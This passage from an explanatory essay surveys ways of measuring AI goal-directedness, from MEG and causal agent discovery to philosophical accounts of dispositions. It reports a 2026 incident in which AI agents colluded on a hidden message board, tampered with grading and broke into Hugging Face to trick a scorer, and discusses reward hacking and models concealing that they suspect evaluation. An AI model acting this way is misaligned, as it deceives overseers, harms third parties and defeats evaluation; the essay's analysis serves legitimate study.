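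In the first experiment they took policies that mostly chose the best action and made between 10 and 90 per cent of the choices random. At 10 per cent, MEG was 2.4 for the true reward and 26.1 for the best-fitting unknown one. Both fell almost to zero as the behaviour became more random. In the second experiment the policies were all optimal, but the goal grew from one square to four, which made it easier to reach:

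| Goal squares | MEG, known reward | MEG, unknown utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

When the goal covers more squares, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that the agent was trying. The score for the known reward therefore falls, apart from a small rise at the end. The score for the unknown function stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so it looks strongly directed at those squares even though the reward also covers others.

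The scores for unknown functions may be too low, because the search is only guaranteed to give a lower bound. In the first row, the score for the unknown function is lower than for the known one, which should not happen if the search includes the true reward and works perfectly. The optimal policy scores 37.8, while a policy that acts at random a tenth of the time scores only 2.4. This is probably because a maximum-entropy policy makes disastrous mistakes less often than harmless ones, while the random actions in the experiment were as likely to be disastrous as harmless. If so, the score depends heavily on what kind of mistakes the agent makes, as well as on how many.

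Calculating MEG requires the ability to run different policies in the environment, and it may become impractical in large ones. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, looked for something easier to compute. They imagine drawing policies in three ways:

- at random from all possible policies
- by drawing a random reward function and finding a policy that does nearly as well as possible on it
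- by the same method, but with a sparse reward function, which gives almost no reward in most situations, so that doing well tends to require looking ahead

A policy's goal-directedness is the probability that a more demanding method would produce it, divided by the probability that a less demanding method would. In practice, researchers estimate this ratio by training a classifier to guess which method produced a policy. If the two methods are equally common and the classifier gives the more demanding one a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The disposition's trigger is being in any of the environment's states, and its manifestation is choosing as a near-optimal pursuer of some reward would.

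In small random environments with ten states and four actions, the best clue was whether a policy stayed where it was. Policies that the classifier rated as more goal-directed stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. Xu and Rivera then trained copies of a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (roughly, every word), and others on only one random token per text, as an analogue of a sparse reward. A classifier using the models' internal activations could tell the two kinds apart, even on a different set of problems. The form of the training feedback therefore leaves a detectable trace, but calling that trace goal-directedness requires a further assumption, since a model can receive sparse feedback without learning to plan ahead.

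### What if actions had different effects?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to prices. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water perfectly, but only by accident, since the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock as a case against *Agents and Devices*, which considers only what a system actually does.

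Their main example is a mouse on ice. Cheese lies to its right with probability 0.9 and to its left with probability 0.1. The mouse chooses a direction, but a quarter of the time it slips and goes the opposite way. If it aims right, it gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.7. If the ice then changes so that the mouse slips three-quarters of the time, aiming right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time and aiming left succeeds 70 per cent of the time. To pass this test, the mouse must find this out and start aiming left, thereby adapting to what its actions do.

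The mouse must have a chance to learn about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish an ordinary variable, such as where the mouse ends up on one occasion, from its "mechanism", the rule or probability that applies on every occasion. The experimenter changes the mechanism and lets the mouse try repeatedly until its behaviour settles down. The trigger is thus a lasting change in the effects of the mouse's actions, the manifestation is a change of policy, and the measure is yes or no.

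Experiments of this kind can also separate means from ends. The mouse might go right to get the cheese or just because it likes the right-hand square. To find out which, the experimenter could stop the mouse's position from affecting whether it gets the cheese. A mouse that cares only about cheese will then stop adjusting to the ice, while one that likes the right-hand square will keep adjusting.

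Researchers can use the same reasoning to find influence that a designer did not intend. Some researchers proposed making content recommenders safer by rewarding them for the clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of for actual clicks. They hoped this would remove the recommender's incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers usually build such a model from records of how past users behaved. If people reacted differently to recommendations, the model would be different, and so would the recommender's policy. By their test, the recommender may still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

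They turned the tests into an algorithm and proved that, under five assumptions, it correctly identifies the agents in a system and their decisions and goals. Some of the assumptions are demanding, such as that agents choose the best available policy in every situation and that the experimenter can change any mechanism at will. Another excludes some cases in which agents share a goal. If a robot wants what a human wants, the algorithm wrongly identifies the two as a single agent.

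A thermostat is not an agent on this definition, because if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, it would keep switching the cooler on whenever the room got cold. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. An AI policy whose weights no longer change is usually similar. It would not adapt to new effects of its actions, but training would have produced a different policy if those effects had been present then. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often owe much of their goal-directedness to the process that created them. This may not help a developer who wants to know about the finished system. A language model might count as an agent without retraining, though, if it could read about the change in its instructions and adapt, as a person would.

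Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, who co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, later criticised it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, partly because it never defines what makes a variable a mechanism. We can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only if we include them. MacDermott and Everitt also prefer to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. But they concede that a maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) score may not carry over to new circumstances, and suggest that calculating MEG under deliberate changes to the environment, as in *Discovering Agents*, might fix this.

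### Revisions and applications since 2025

Several newer measures keep the general approach but change what they compare a system with. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines an "intention quotient" by placing a policy between the worst and the best possible ones:

(P − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

P is the probability that the system reaches a given outcome, and the other two terms are the lowest and highest probabilities that any available policy could achieve. The mouse that goes to the cheese 90 per cent of the time scores 0.9 and the one that goes there 10 per cent of the time scores 0.1, so this measure, unlike MEG, distinguishes seeking from avoiding. The gap between the lowest and highest probabilities shows how much influence the system had on the outcome. If the gap is small, the system's behaviour is poor evidence of what it intended.

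*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines a model as goal-directed to the extent that it has a "propensity" to use whatever resources and abilities it has to pursue a goal it is given. Everitt and colleagues score the model against what it could achieve with its own abilities, not against a perfect performance. The user states the task that triggers the propensity, so the researcher does not need to infer the goal.

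*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, describes a test by Chiappetta and Mahari that uses graded levels instead of a formula. At the lowest level of "purpose", a system only reacts. To place a system higher, evaluators check whether its goal stays stable when instructions are ambiguous or when someone tries to redirect it. This stability is close to Nagel's persistence, with hostile users as the disturbance.

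Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested something closer to plasticity. They had the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate to a goal square in grids between 7 and 15 squares wide, and compared its moves with the best possible ones. It did worse on larger grids and grids with more walls. They then mirrored or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal, which left the task equally hard. These changes made no statistically significant difference to its performance, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to the look of a particular grid.

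In grids where the key opened nothing, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of the model's suboptimal moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model collected the key 67 per cent of the time. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of those runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grid without a key. These results could mean that the model had a weak second goal, or only that it had a habit of treating keys as useful.

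Arghal and colleagues also trained classifiers to read the model's internal activations, partly because behaviour leaves such questions open. They recovered a rough map of where the model was and where the goal lay, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. A move that is wrong on the real grid may be sensible on the model's own map. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) goes further and argues that any adequate account of agency must look at the mechanisms that produce behaviour, because otherwise we risk mistaking an imitation of agency for agency. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its definition on the causal one in *Discovering Agents* but also requires that the system can represent how actions lead to outcomes.

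Other theorists still work from behaviour alone. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) does so and accepts that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent and derive bounds on its behaviour in environments where nobody has observed it. The bounds are a theoretical limit on what we can infer from behavioural data, so a better method of analysing the same data would not remove it.

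### What each definition holds fixed and what it varies

| Definition | Holds fixed | Varies | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent or device (2018) | One observed path and its environment | The possible goals and rules behind the path | A probability |
| Adaptation to new effects (2022) | The variables in the model | How actions lead to outcomes | Yes or no |
| MEG (2024) | The policy and its environment | The assumed level of success and, if unknown, the goal | Zero or more nats |
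| Ratio of sampling methods (2024) | The policy and its environment | The reward functions behind the policies used for comparison | A ratio |
| Intention quotient (2025) | The environment and the outcome | The policies used for comparison, from worst to best | 0 to 1 |
| Use of abilities (2025) | The stated goal and the model's measured abilities | How fully the model uses those abilities | Usually 0 to 1 |

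Only the 2022 definition, from *Discovering Agents*, requires someone to change how the world works and see whether the system responds. The others mostly vary the researcher's hypotheses or the standard of comparison. MEG covers different situations, since the cheese can be on either side, but only those that the environment already contains. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that always went left would score as well as one that looked for it. *Discovering Agents* is the most faithful to the idea of a disposition because it tests what a system would do if conditions changed. It is also the hardest to apply. Changing the ice under a simulated mouse is easy, but if a large AI system can adapt only through training, each experiment requires training it again.

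The definitions can disagree about a thermostat. Given a choice between heating and not heating, a working thermostat does exactly what we would predict if its goal were a steady temperature, so it has the highest possible maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) for that goal. *Agents and Devices* treats it as a borderline case, and *Discovering Agents* does not count it as an agent unless we include its designers.

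## Is it circular to explain what an AI does by its goal?

A household robot rolls into the kitchen, and its owner says it wanted to get there. Asked how she knows, she says that is where it went. Her explanation amounts to "it went to the kitchen because it went to the kitchen". Explaining the spread of dark moths by their fitness is just as circular if fitness means having spread. Any account in which observers infer an AI system's goal from its behaviour and then use the goal to explain that behaviour is open to the same objection.

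The owner can reply, as Mills and Beatty did about fitness, that she means a disposition, which includes what the robot would do if something blocked its usual route. That part of her claim is informative, but she has given no reason to believe it, because she has seen only the one trip.

### Circular explanations and empty ones

Inferring a cause from the effect it explains is legitimate. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash and then explain the rash by the measles. The diagnosis is useful because measles has other effects she can check, such as antibodies in the patient's blood. *Dogma and Doubt* applies the same standard to biology. A causal claim has the form "if this, then that", and an empirical theory has to specify independent observations for each part. Unlike the doctor, the robot's owner has specified observations only for the "that".

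A claim is empty if it would fit whatever happened, which is a separate fault from circularity. The owner's claim is circular as she defends it, but it isn't empty, because she would probably be wrong if someone closed the kitchen door and the robot made no attempt to find another way in. A claim can also be empty without being circular. Suppose a mathematician proves, before anyone switches the robot on, that its behaviour will maximise some utility function. Her evidence doesn't come from the behaviour, but her claim would be true whatever the robot did, so it doesn't help us predict where the robot will go.

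### A utility function for any behaviour

The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that a well-known line of reasoning about advanced AI is empty in this way. The reasoning starts from the fact that circular preferences can lose someone money. Someone who pays a penny to swap tea for coffee, another to swap coffee for cocoa and a third to swap cocoa for tea ends up with the tea she started with and three pennies fewer. A very capable AI system would presumably avoid such losses. Mathematicians have proved that anyone whose preferences meet a few conditions, such as not being circular, chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Some people concluded that very capable systems must be goal-directed.

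*Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* states Shah's objection as two premises: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. Maximising a utility function therefore doesn't make behaviour goal-directed. We can prove the first premise by assigning a utility of 1 to the whole history of what the system did and 0 to every other possible history. The system has then done as well as it could. Even the woman with the tea was maximising something, if we suppose that she valued exactly that series of swaps. AI Impacts gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground, whose utility function returns 1 if it does whatever it in fact does in each situation.

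A small example shows the problem with such a function. A robot passes ten junctions, turning left or right at each. Every junction has a lamp on the left or the right, in no particular order, and the robot always turns towards the lamp. Ten turns can form 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sequences, and Shah's function gives 1 to the sequence that occurred and 0 to the other 1,023. Picking out one sequence among 1,024 takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, one for each junction. A plain list of the turns also takes ten bits, so the utility function only restates the list.

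The function also doesn't predict the robot's turn at the eleventh junction. We could extend it to reward either a left or a right turn there, and the robot's record gives us no reason to prefer one. But "move towards the light" predicts the turn once we know where the eleventh lamp is. Its predictions could also have been wrong at any of the first ten junctions. A robot that turned at random would have had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching the lamps all ten times.

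Another version of Shah's function assigns 1 to whatever the robot *would* do at each junction, including those it never reaches. This function does imply which way the robot will turn next, but only someone who already knew that could write the function down.

AI Impacts replies that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs a system actually has, not on whether an outsider can rationalise its behaviour. If the woman cares about her pennies and not about the swaps, she is making a mistake, even if an onlooker could invent a function that fits her choices. That seems right, but it helps only if we can find out what a system's actual preferences are.

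### Which goals should count?

One way to make goal explanations less empty is to allow only utility functions that depend on the state of the world at some time, not on the history that led to it. The woman's three swaps would not maximize any utility function that values pennies and depends only on what she ends up holding. But this rule also excludes some ordinary goals, such as keeping a promise or winning without cheating, which depend on how the final state came about.

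A more flexible remedy is to prefer simple goals. *Comment on coherence arguments* accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but says the argument misses a connection. It proposes judging goal-directedness by whether maximising a utility function is the best and simplest explanation of what the system does. The robot at the junctions passes this test because "move towards the light" is much shorter than a long list of turns. The twitching creature fails because its utility function is as complicated as its twitches.

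Requiring simplicity keeps an explanation by goals from being empty, but it doesn't exclude simple rules that aren't goals. A system that always chooses the option whose name comes first alphabetically is simple to describe and easy to predict, but it isn't trying to achieve anything. This is why *Agents and Devices* compared goals with reflexes.

Simple rules can also fit by luck if an observer has enough of them to choose from. Suppose she has a hundred unrelated rules, such as "move towards the light", "move away from noise" and "alternate". If a robot turns at random, the probability that at least one of the hundred fits all ten turns is about 9 per cent, compared with 1 in 1,024 for a single rule she picked in advance. She can correct for this by choosing her rule and then watching the robot at ten more junctions. A rule that fitted by luck the first time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting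 all ten again.

Some defenders of the original reasoning have a more practical answer to Shah, which is that training would tend to remove the odd preferences his construction needs. Developers train AI systems by grading results, and a system that wasted its effort going round in circles would get poor grades. This is plausible for systems trained on long tasks with measurable results. But defenders who give this answer concede Shah's logical point, because their conclusion now depends on how people train AI systems and not on the theorem alone.

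### New situations and convenient beliefs

Testing a goal in new situations addresses circularity as well as emptiness. Once the observer has predicted the eleventh turn, the first ten are her evidence for the goal, and the goal helps to explain the eleventh. She can also choose situations that separate rival goals, as Wright did with his plankton. If the lamps are warm, the robot may have been seeking heat rather than light, and she can test this by placing a cold lamp opposite a dark heater and seeing which one the robot turns toward.

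But a goal yields a prediction only when combined with an assumption about what the system believes. If the robot turns away from the lamp, the observer can say that it mistook a reflection for the lamp. For almost any goal and any action, some belief would make the action sensible, so an observer who can invent beliefs freely can keep any goal she likes. Attributing goals then becomes empty again, even if the goals are simple. To prevent this, she needs evidence about the belief that doesn't come from the action she is explaining, such as a camera image in which the reflection is brighter than the lamp.

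### Judging the design first

A third remedy is to find evidence for the goal before the behaviour occurs. Biologists have long defended the concept of fitness in a similar way. In *Darwin's Untimely Burial*, an essay included in *Ever Since Darwin* (1977), Stephen Jay Gould argued that some traits are better designs for a changed environment by "an engineer's criterion", whether or not they go on to spread. In his example, the climate grew colder before the woolly mammoth evolved its shaggy coat. An engineer could have worked out that thick hair would help, without having to count offspring.

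Biologists make such judgements precise with optimality models, which calculate how an organism would behave if it were as well designed as its circumstances allow. Imagine a bird that breaks snails by dropping them on rocks. A snail takes on average ten drops to break from 3 metres, four from 5 metres and three from 8 metres. The bird has to climb before every drop, so it climbs 30, 20 or 24 metres per snail, and 5 metres is the best of the three heights. A biologist can therefore predict, before looking at any nests, that birds that drop snails from about 5 metres will feed with less effort and, other things being equal, raise more chicks. Offspring counts can then confirm or refute this prediction.

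The prediction is independent of the counts only if the biologist decides beforehand what the birds gain by being efficient. If she can say that they are saving energy when they drop snails from 5 metres and avoiding hawks when they drop them from 2, the model will fit any height. Birch (2015) quotes textbooks to show that ecologists often base these models on the assumption that natural selection maximises fitness. A model based on this assumption can't test it, and the assumption doesn't settle whether energy is a good stand-in for fitness in this bird.

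Developers also have evidence about an AI system's goal before it acts. They know what they rewarded in training and what instructions they gave, and they may be able to find a representation of a goal inside the network. Unlike the biologist, though, they also have to use their evidence to identify which outcome the system pursues, and a training reward usually leaves several candidates. If the junction robot was rewarded whenever light fell on its sensor, it may have learned to reach lamps, to keep light on its sensor or to do whatever earns reward. The reward does make other goals less likely, such as finding the quietest corner.

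### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI system must exploit a specified weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI reported that the agents had broken in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research then examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their work. They concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior,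 reasoning and collaboration*).

Someone who knew only about the break-in could not tell which of these motives was behind it, since Hugging Face might have held both solutions and clues about the scorer. Citing the break-in as proof of either motive would be circular. Wijk and colleagues had other evidence, much of it from before the break-in.

The agents could already produce the flags. They had found an unauthorised message board where they could talk to each other, and within four hours they had a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt's summary of the investigation (2026). The attack began more than two days later. The agents did not simply submit the flags because they believed that the scorer would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had not used the specified weakness, so a stolen flag would not have helped them either. A worked solution might have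 helped, but the tasks were often impossible, and many agents were already confident that their own task was impossible.

They had also been working on the scorer for days. From the evening of 9 July until the attack, most activity on the board went into making the cheat look legitimate, for example by altering records or tampering with the grading. Some agents built "trip-wires", scripts that would detect the scorer reading the flag file and send details to the board. A trip-wire could fire only after its builder had submitted its work and stopped running, so the builder could not use what it revealed. Building one makes sense as research into the scorer for the other agents' benefit, but an agent looking for the solution to its own task would have had no reason to do it.

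A third kind of evidence came from the reasoning that the agents wrote down before they acted. Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, so most had both interests. When asked to pick one main motive for each agent, the AI chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent.

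These percentages are the weakest part of the case. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the classifications in detail, and they thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might seek other agents' records to learn about the scorer. GPT-5.6 Sol did the classifying, but about 5 per cent of the attackers were instances of the same model, and it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. Written reasoning is also itself an output of the system, and it may not reflect what drives the system's actions. The agents' earlier projects are better evidence because they took effort and the alternative motive does not explain them well.

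The events after the break-in are suggestive but hard to interpret. One leading agent had others search Hugging Face's systems for a link to the machines that ran their tasks. They found none, and the leading agent seemed to lose interest, but its record ends shortly afterwards. Early on 12 July, many other agents stopped at the same moment for unknown reasons, so activity would have fallen regardless of their goals.

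The explanation also relies on the agents' false belief that OpenAI's scorer would read their records. It did not, and an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. An observer who knew this but not what the agents believed would find it strange that agents trying to pass held the flags back for days. There is evidence for this belief besides the behaviour it is used to explain. The agents had read the ExploitGym paper, and they called the scorer strict in messages to each other long before the attack. A commenter on LessWrong's post about the *Brief independent investigation* added that ExploitGym's public code does penalise agents that first see the flag by an unintended route.

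The investigation lacked an experiment to separate the possible motives, as the cold lamp and the heater would for the robot. Researchers could give similar agents the scorer's code and see whether they still attacked, then repeat the test with worked solutions. Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it, even for its own researchers. Their conclusion about what most of these agents were pursuing that week is well supported, but it is much weaker evidence of what the same model would pursue elsewhere.

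### Survival of the fittest motive

The investigation's agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. METR wants future investigations to cover this, and an account of training could provide evidence about a system's motives before it acts. The behavioural selection model, which AI safety researchers have developed from older ideas, is an attempt at such an account. It treats an AI system as a collection of "cognitive patterns", computations that influence what the system does. A pattern's influence is the difference it makes to the system's actions. Researchers could in principle measure this by removing the pattern and seeing how much the probabilities of those actions change. Training selects a pattern by increasing its influence. The model's central principle is that we should expect patterns whose resulting behaviour causes training to select them.

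This sounds like "survival of the fittest", and the researchers call such patterns "fit". On its own, the principle means little more than that patterns gain influence if they do what makes patterns gain influence. As with natural selection, the testable claims are in the particular models people apply it to. Here, each application needs a causal diagram showing how a system's actions lead to reward and how reward changes the system.

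Suppose developers train a system on 100 programming tasks and reward it whenever its code passes a task's tests, but in ten tasks the tests are faulty and reject correct code. A pattern that writes correct code will earn 90 rewards, while one that writes whatever passes the tests can earn 100. From the diagram and these numbers, we can predict before training that the second pattern will tend to gain influence at the expense of the first. This defines a pattern's fitness by its expected effects, much as Mills and Beatty defined an organism's, and the actual result could differ. Sober (2001), in *Two Faces of Fitness*, calls fitness both "an ecological descriptor and a mathematical predictor". In the AI model, the diagram is the description and the expected gain in influence is the prediction.

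The diagram can also be wrong in ways that change the prediction. For example, it might omit that developers inspect the trained system and refuse to release it if they catch it cheating. Once the diagram includes that inspection, a pattern that pursues reward by any means may no longer be the fittest.

Even a correct diagram may not settle which motive a system has. In the simplest version of the model, at least three kinds of system would do equally well in training. One has reward as its goal. Another has a goal in the distant future, such as a world full of paperclips, and earns reward so that its developers will release it. The third has no overall goal, only a patchwork of habits that each suit some of the tasks. The model also defines "motivation" so broadly that it can describe any behaviour, since we can always posit, for each situation, a motive to do exactly what the system does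 there. Its proponents accept this and find it useful because it lets them describe goals and mere habits in the same terms. But this is Shah's construction again, and calling something a motivation in this sense doesn't yet distinguish a goal from a list of actions.

Further tests can distinguish some of the candidate motives. Developers could credibly offer a system a high reward for doing something harmful. A system that cares only about reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then train the tendency away, while one that cares about keeping its influence should refuse. Because these predictions differ in a situation that ordinary training may not include, the result would be evidence about the system's motive.

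The model's proponents also don't expect training to produce the fittest patterns every time, because some patterns are more likely to be there from the start and others may never appear. For example, a system can't learn to exploit faulty tests if it never happens to try. If the honest programmer in the earlier example came out ahead, a defender could always make the excuse that the cheating pattern had been unlikely to arise, just as a biologist could attribute any awkward result to drift. Developers can check whether that is true in a given case by searching the training logs for times when the system submitted code written to pass a faulty test and was rewarded for it.

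## Can a system have a goal that it never reaches or never shows?

Most people would say that a cat crouching in front of a mousehole all afternoon is trying to catch a mouse, even if no mouse comes out. The philosopher Israel Scheffler used this case in 1963 against theories like Braithwaite's, in which observers attribute a goal to a system after seeing similar systems reach it by various routes. Tugby calls the difficulty the problem of failure. Some systems hardly ever reach their goals. A badly tuned missile, for example, may overcorrect so strongly that it swings past its target every time. A definition based on results can't distinguish it from a missile that isn't aiming at anything.

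If we drop the requirement of success, the cat's crouching fits too many goals, since it might be waiting for a mouse, a bird or a bowl of cream. We could say that the cat's goal is whatever it intends, but Braithwaite and Nagel wanted to explain goals without appealing to intentions. Other philosophers proposed that a system's goal is whatever it represents internally as its goal. Tugby finds it hard to see how simple systems could have such representations. The proposal suits language models better than thermostats, since Arghal and colleagues could recover a goal's rough location from a model's activations.

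The most obvious fix is to define the cat's goal by what it would do. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have chased it, and this can be true even if no mouse ever comes. Biologists took the same step when they redefined fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce, rather than as actual survival and reproduction.

But Scheffler pointed out that the cat would also have gone to a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so the simplest version of the repair implies that it was crouching at the mousehole to get cream. Asking what the crouching depends on picks out the goal of that behaviour from all the things the cat likes. If the cat learned that crouching there never led to a mouse, it would presumably stop, but it would carry on if it learned that crouching never led to cream. *Discovering Agents* applies much the same test to its mouse on ice.

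### Finks, masks and mimics

Definitions of this kind can still go wrong when something interferes. We might define a wire as "live" if current would flow when a conductor touched it. In 1994, the philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but it doesn't meet the definition because current would never flow.

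Tugby applies the idea of a fink to a cat hunting mice. Just as a mouse appears, the cat's owner brings out salmon, which the cat much prefers. The cat would not have caught the mouse, but it was hunting mice until the salmon appeared. Lowell Nissen raised a similar case against Nagel in 1981, in which someone wants to unlock a door but would give up if they saw an intimidating lock.

A fink works by changing the thing that has the disposition, so in 1997 David Lewis added the condition that the thing keeps the basis of its disposition for long enough. For the cat, the definition becomes "if a mouse appeared, and the cat kept the relevant psychological and physical properties for long enough, it would catch the mouse". The salmon is no longer a counterexample, because it changes what the cat wants.

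Lewis's condition doesn't help when the interference leaves the thing unchanged. In Alexander Bird's 1998 example, a pile of uranium above its critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction. Boron rods prevent the reaction by absorbing radiation, but the uranium keeps its disposition. Philosophers call the rods a mask, or an antidote. Similarly, if a falcon's prey cast strange shadows that made the falcon miss, the shadows could mask its goal.

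Lewis gave an example of the opposite error. A styrofoam dish isn't fragile, but it makes a distinctive noise when struck, and a man who hates the noise will come and tear the dish apart if he hears it. The dish would break if struck, so the definition wrongly counts it as fragile. The man is called a mimic because he produces the behaviour though the dish lacks the disposition. Tugby finds a similar case in Douglas Ehring's example of a bird of prey that tries to kill but nearly always only wounds, and so behaves just as we would expect of a bird whose goal was to wound.

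Andrew Woodfield had seen in 1976 that a definition of this kind would need a clause about obstacles, roughly that the behaviour would have ended in the outcome if no obstacles had been present. A list of obstacles would never be complete, because it would have to include salmon, shadows, closed doors, dogs and so on. If an obstacle is instead anything that prevents the outcome, the clause means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is also true of a brick.

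### Counting cases instead of excluding them

In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman proposed that a thing is disposed to do something in certain conditions if it would do it in a suitable proportion of the cases where those conditions hold. Of a hundred ways a mouse might come out of its hole, say three involve someone offering the cat salmon, five involve a barking dog, and in most of the others the cat catches the mouse. We can call the cat disposed to catch mice without a clause that excludes abnormal cases. A dish that would break when struck only if someone nearby hated the noise and smashed it isn't fragile, because in most cases no such person is nearby.

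The expected number of offspring works in a similar way. The risk of lightning lowers an organism's expected number by an amount that depends on how likely a strike is, so biologists don't need to exclude lightning as interference. A propensity account that averages over everything that might happen therefore has an advantage over one that excludes disasters, as Mills and Beatty's does.

The word "suitable" leaves some difficult choices open, however. A glass breaks in most falls onto stone but few onto carpet, so its fragility depends on which falls we count and how many breakages we require. Tugby also mentions Barbara Vetter's worry that the account may be trivial. This could happen, for example, if we describe each case in complete detail. Saying that the glass would break in a given case then adds nothing, because the description already includes whether it breaks.

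The account also has trouble with goals that a system consistently fails to reach. Ehring's bird nearly always wounds its prey and rarely kills it, so the account gives it the wrong goal. The same problem arises for a beginner who loses every game of chess against a strong program, though he is clearly trying to win. We could instead count how often he makes moves that improve his chances of winning. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) does something like this, because it allows for any average level of success. But those moves may also improve his chances of other outcomes, such as a long game.

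Tugby suspects that searching for a better formula is a mistake, and explores the alternative that dispositions are real properties, or "powers", that we can't reduce to facts about what would happen. On this view, the cat has a power directed at catching mice, which explains why it would chase a mouse if one appeared. The cat can have this power even if it never chases a mouse, so failure is no longer a puzzle. Philosophers disagree about what this directedness is. Some compare it to the way a thought can be about something that doesn't exist, some treat it as a relation between properties, and some think it can't be explained in terms of anything more basic.

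Tugby admits that impossible goals may be a difficulty for his view. Suppose someone asks a program to prove a false statement. The program may search for years, but it can't have a power to prove what has no proof. A defender could say that it has a more general power to prove any provable statement it receives. That describes the program well enough, but it leaves out the program's current goal of proving this particular statement.

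Realism is also of limited use to developers. It allows a system to have a goal it has never shown, but a developer must still infer that goal from the system's behaviour, internal computation and training. The concepts of finks, masks and mimics are useful here whichever theory is right, because they describe ways a test can mislead.

### Filters and roles

An output filter on a language model is a mask. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a filter that blocks every harmful output a model produces. The model and filter together can't give users harmful output, but the model keeps its general ability to produce it, much as a vase in thick bubble wrap is still breakable. Likewise, if a model tries to insult its users and a filter deletes every insult, the model still has that goal, though users see no sign of it.

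According to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic sells the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, but Mythos has more permissive safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity. A tester who compared their answers to questions about hacking might conclude that they had different dispositions. The two products do, but the underlying model has the same dispositions in both.

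A model playing a role can be a mimic. If a user asks it to write as a villain who wants to escape from a laboratory, it may write pages of escape plans without being disposed to escape. Harding and Sharadin give a simpler example about abilities, in which a user tells a model to answer 57 to any question, then asks it for the sum of 23 and 34. The model answers correctly, but we can't infer from this whether it can add.

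In both cases we can detect the mimic by changing the circumstances. If the user asks for the sum of 24 and 34, a model following the earlier instruction will still answer 57. If the user asks for a timid clerk instead of a villain, the escape plans should disappear. If they keep appearing whatever role the user requests, the role doesn't explain them. A model playing a role can still do real damage if it has access to tools, so a developer may need to stop the behaviour before finding out whether it is a mimic.

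### When a model suspects a test

A test can also fail because the model responds to different conditions from the ones the tester had in mind. Suppose a developer tests whether a model cheats when nobody is checking, but the model suspects that somebody is. Good behaviour then shows how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and the test may never have triggered the disposition the developer asked about.

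Such suspicion is now common. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and complains that Anthropic gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The 43 and 96 per cent figures aren't comparable, because a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it.

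A model's output is a poor guide to whether it suspects it is being evaluated. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports AISI's results for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The figures for its predecessor were 72 and 11 per cent.

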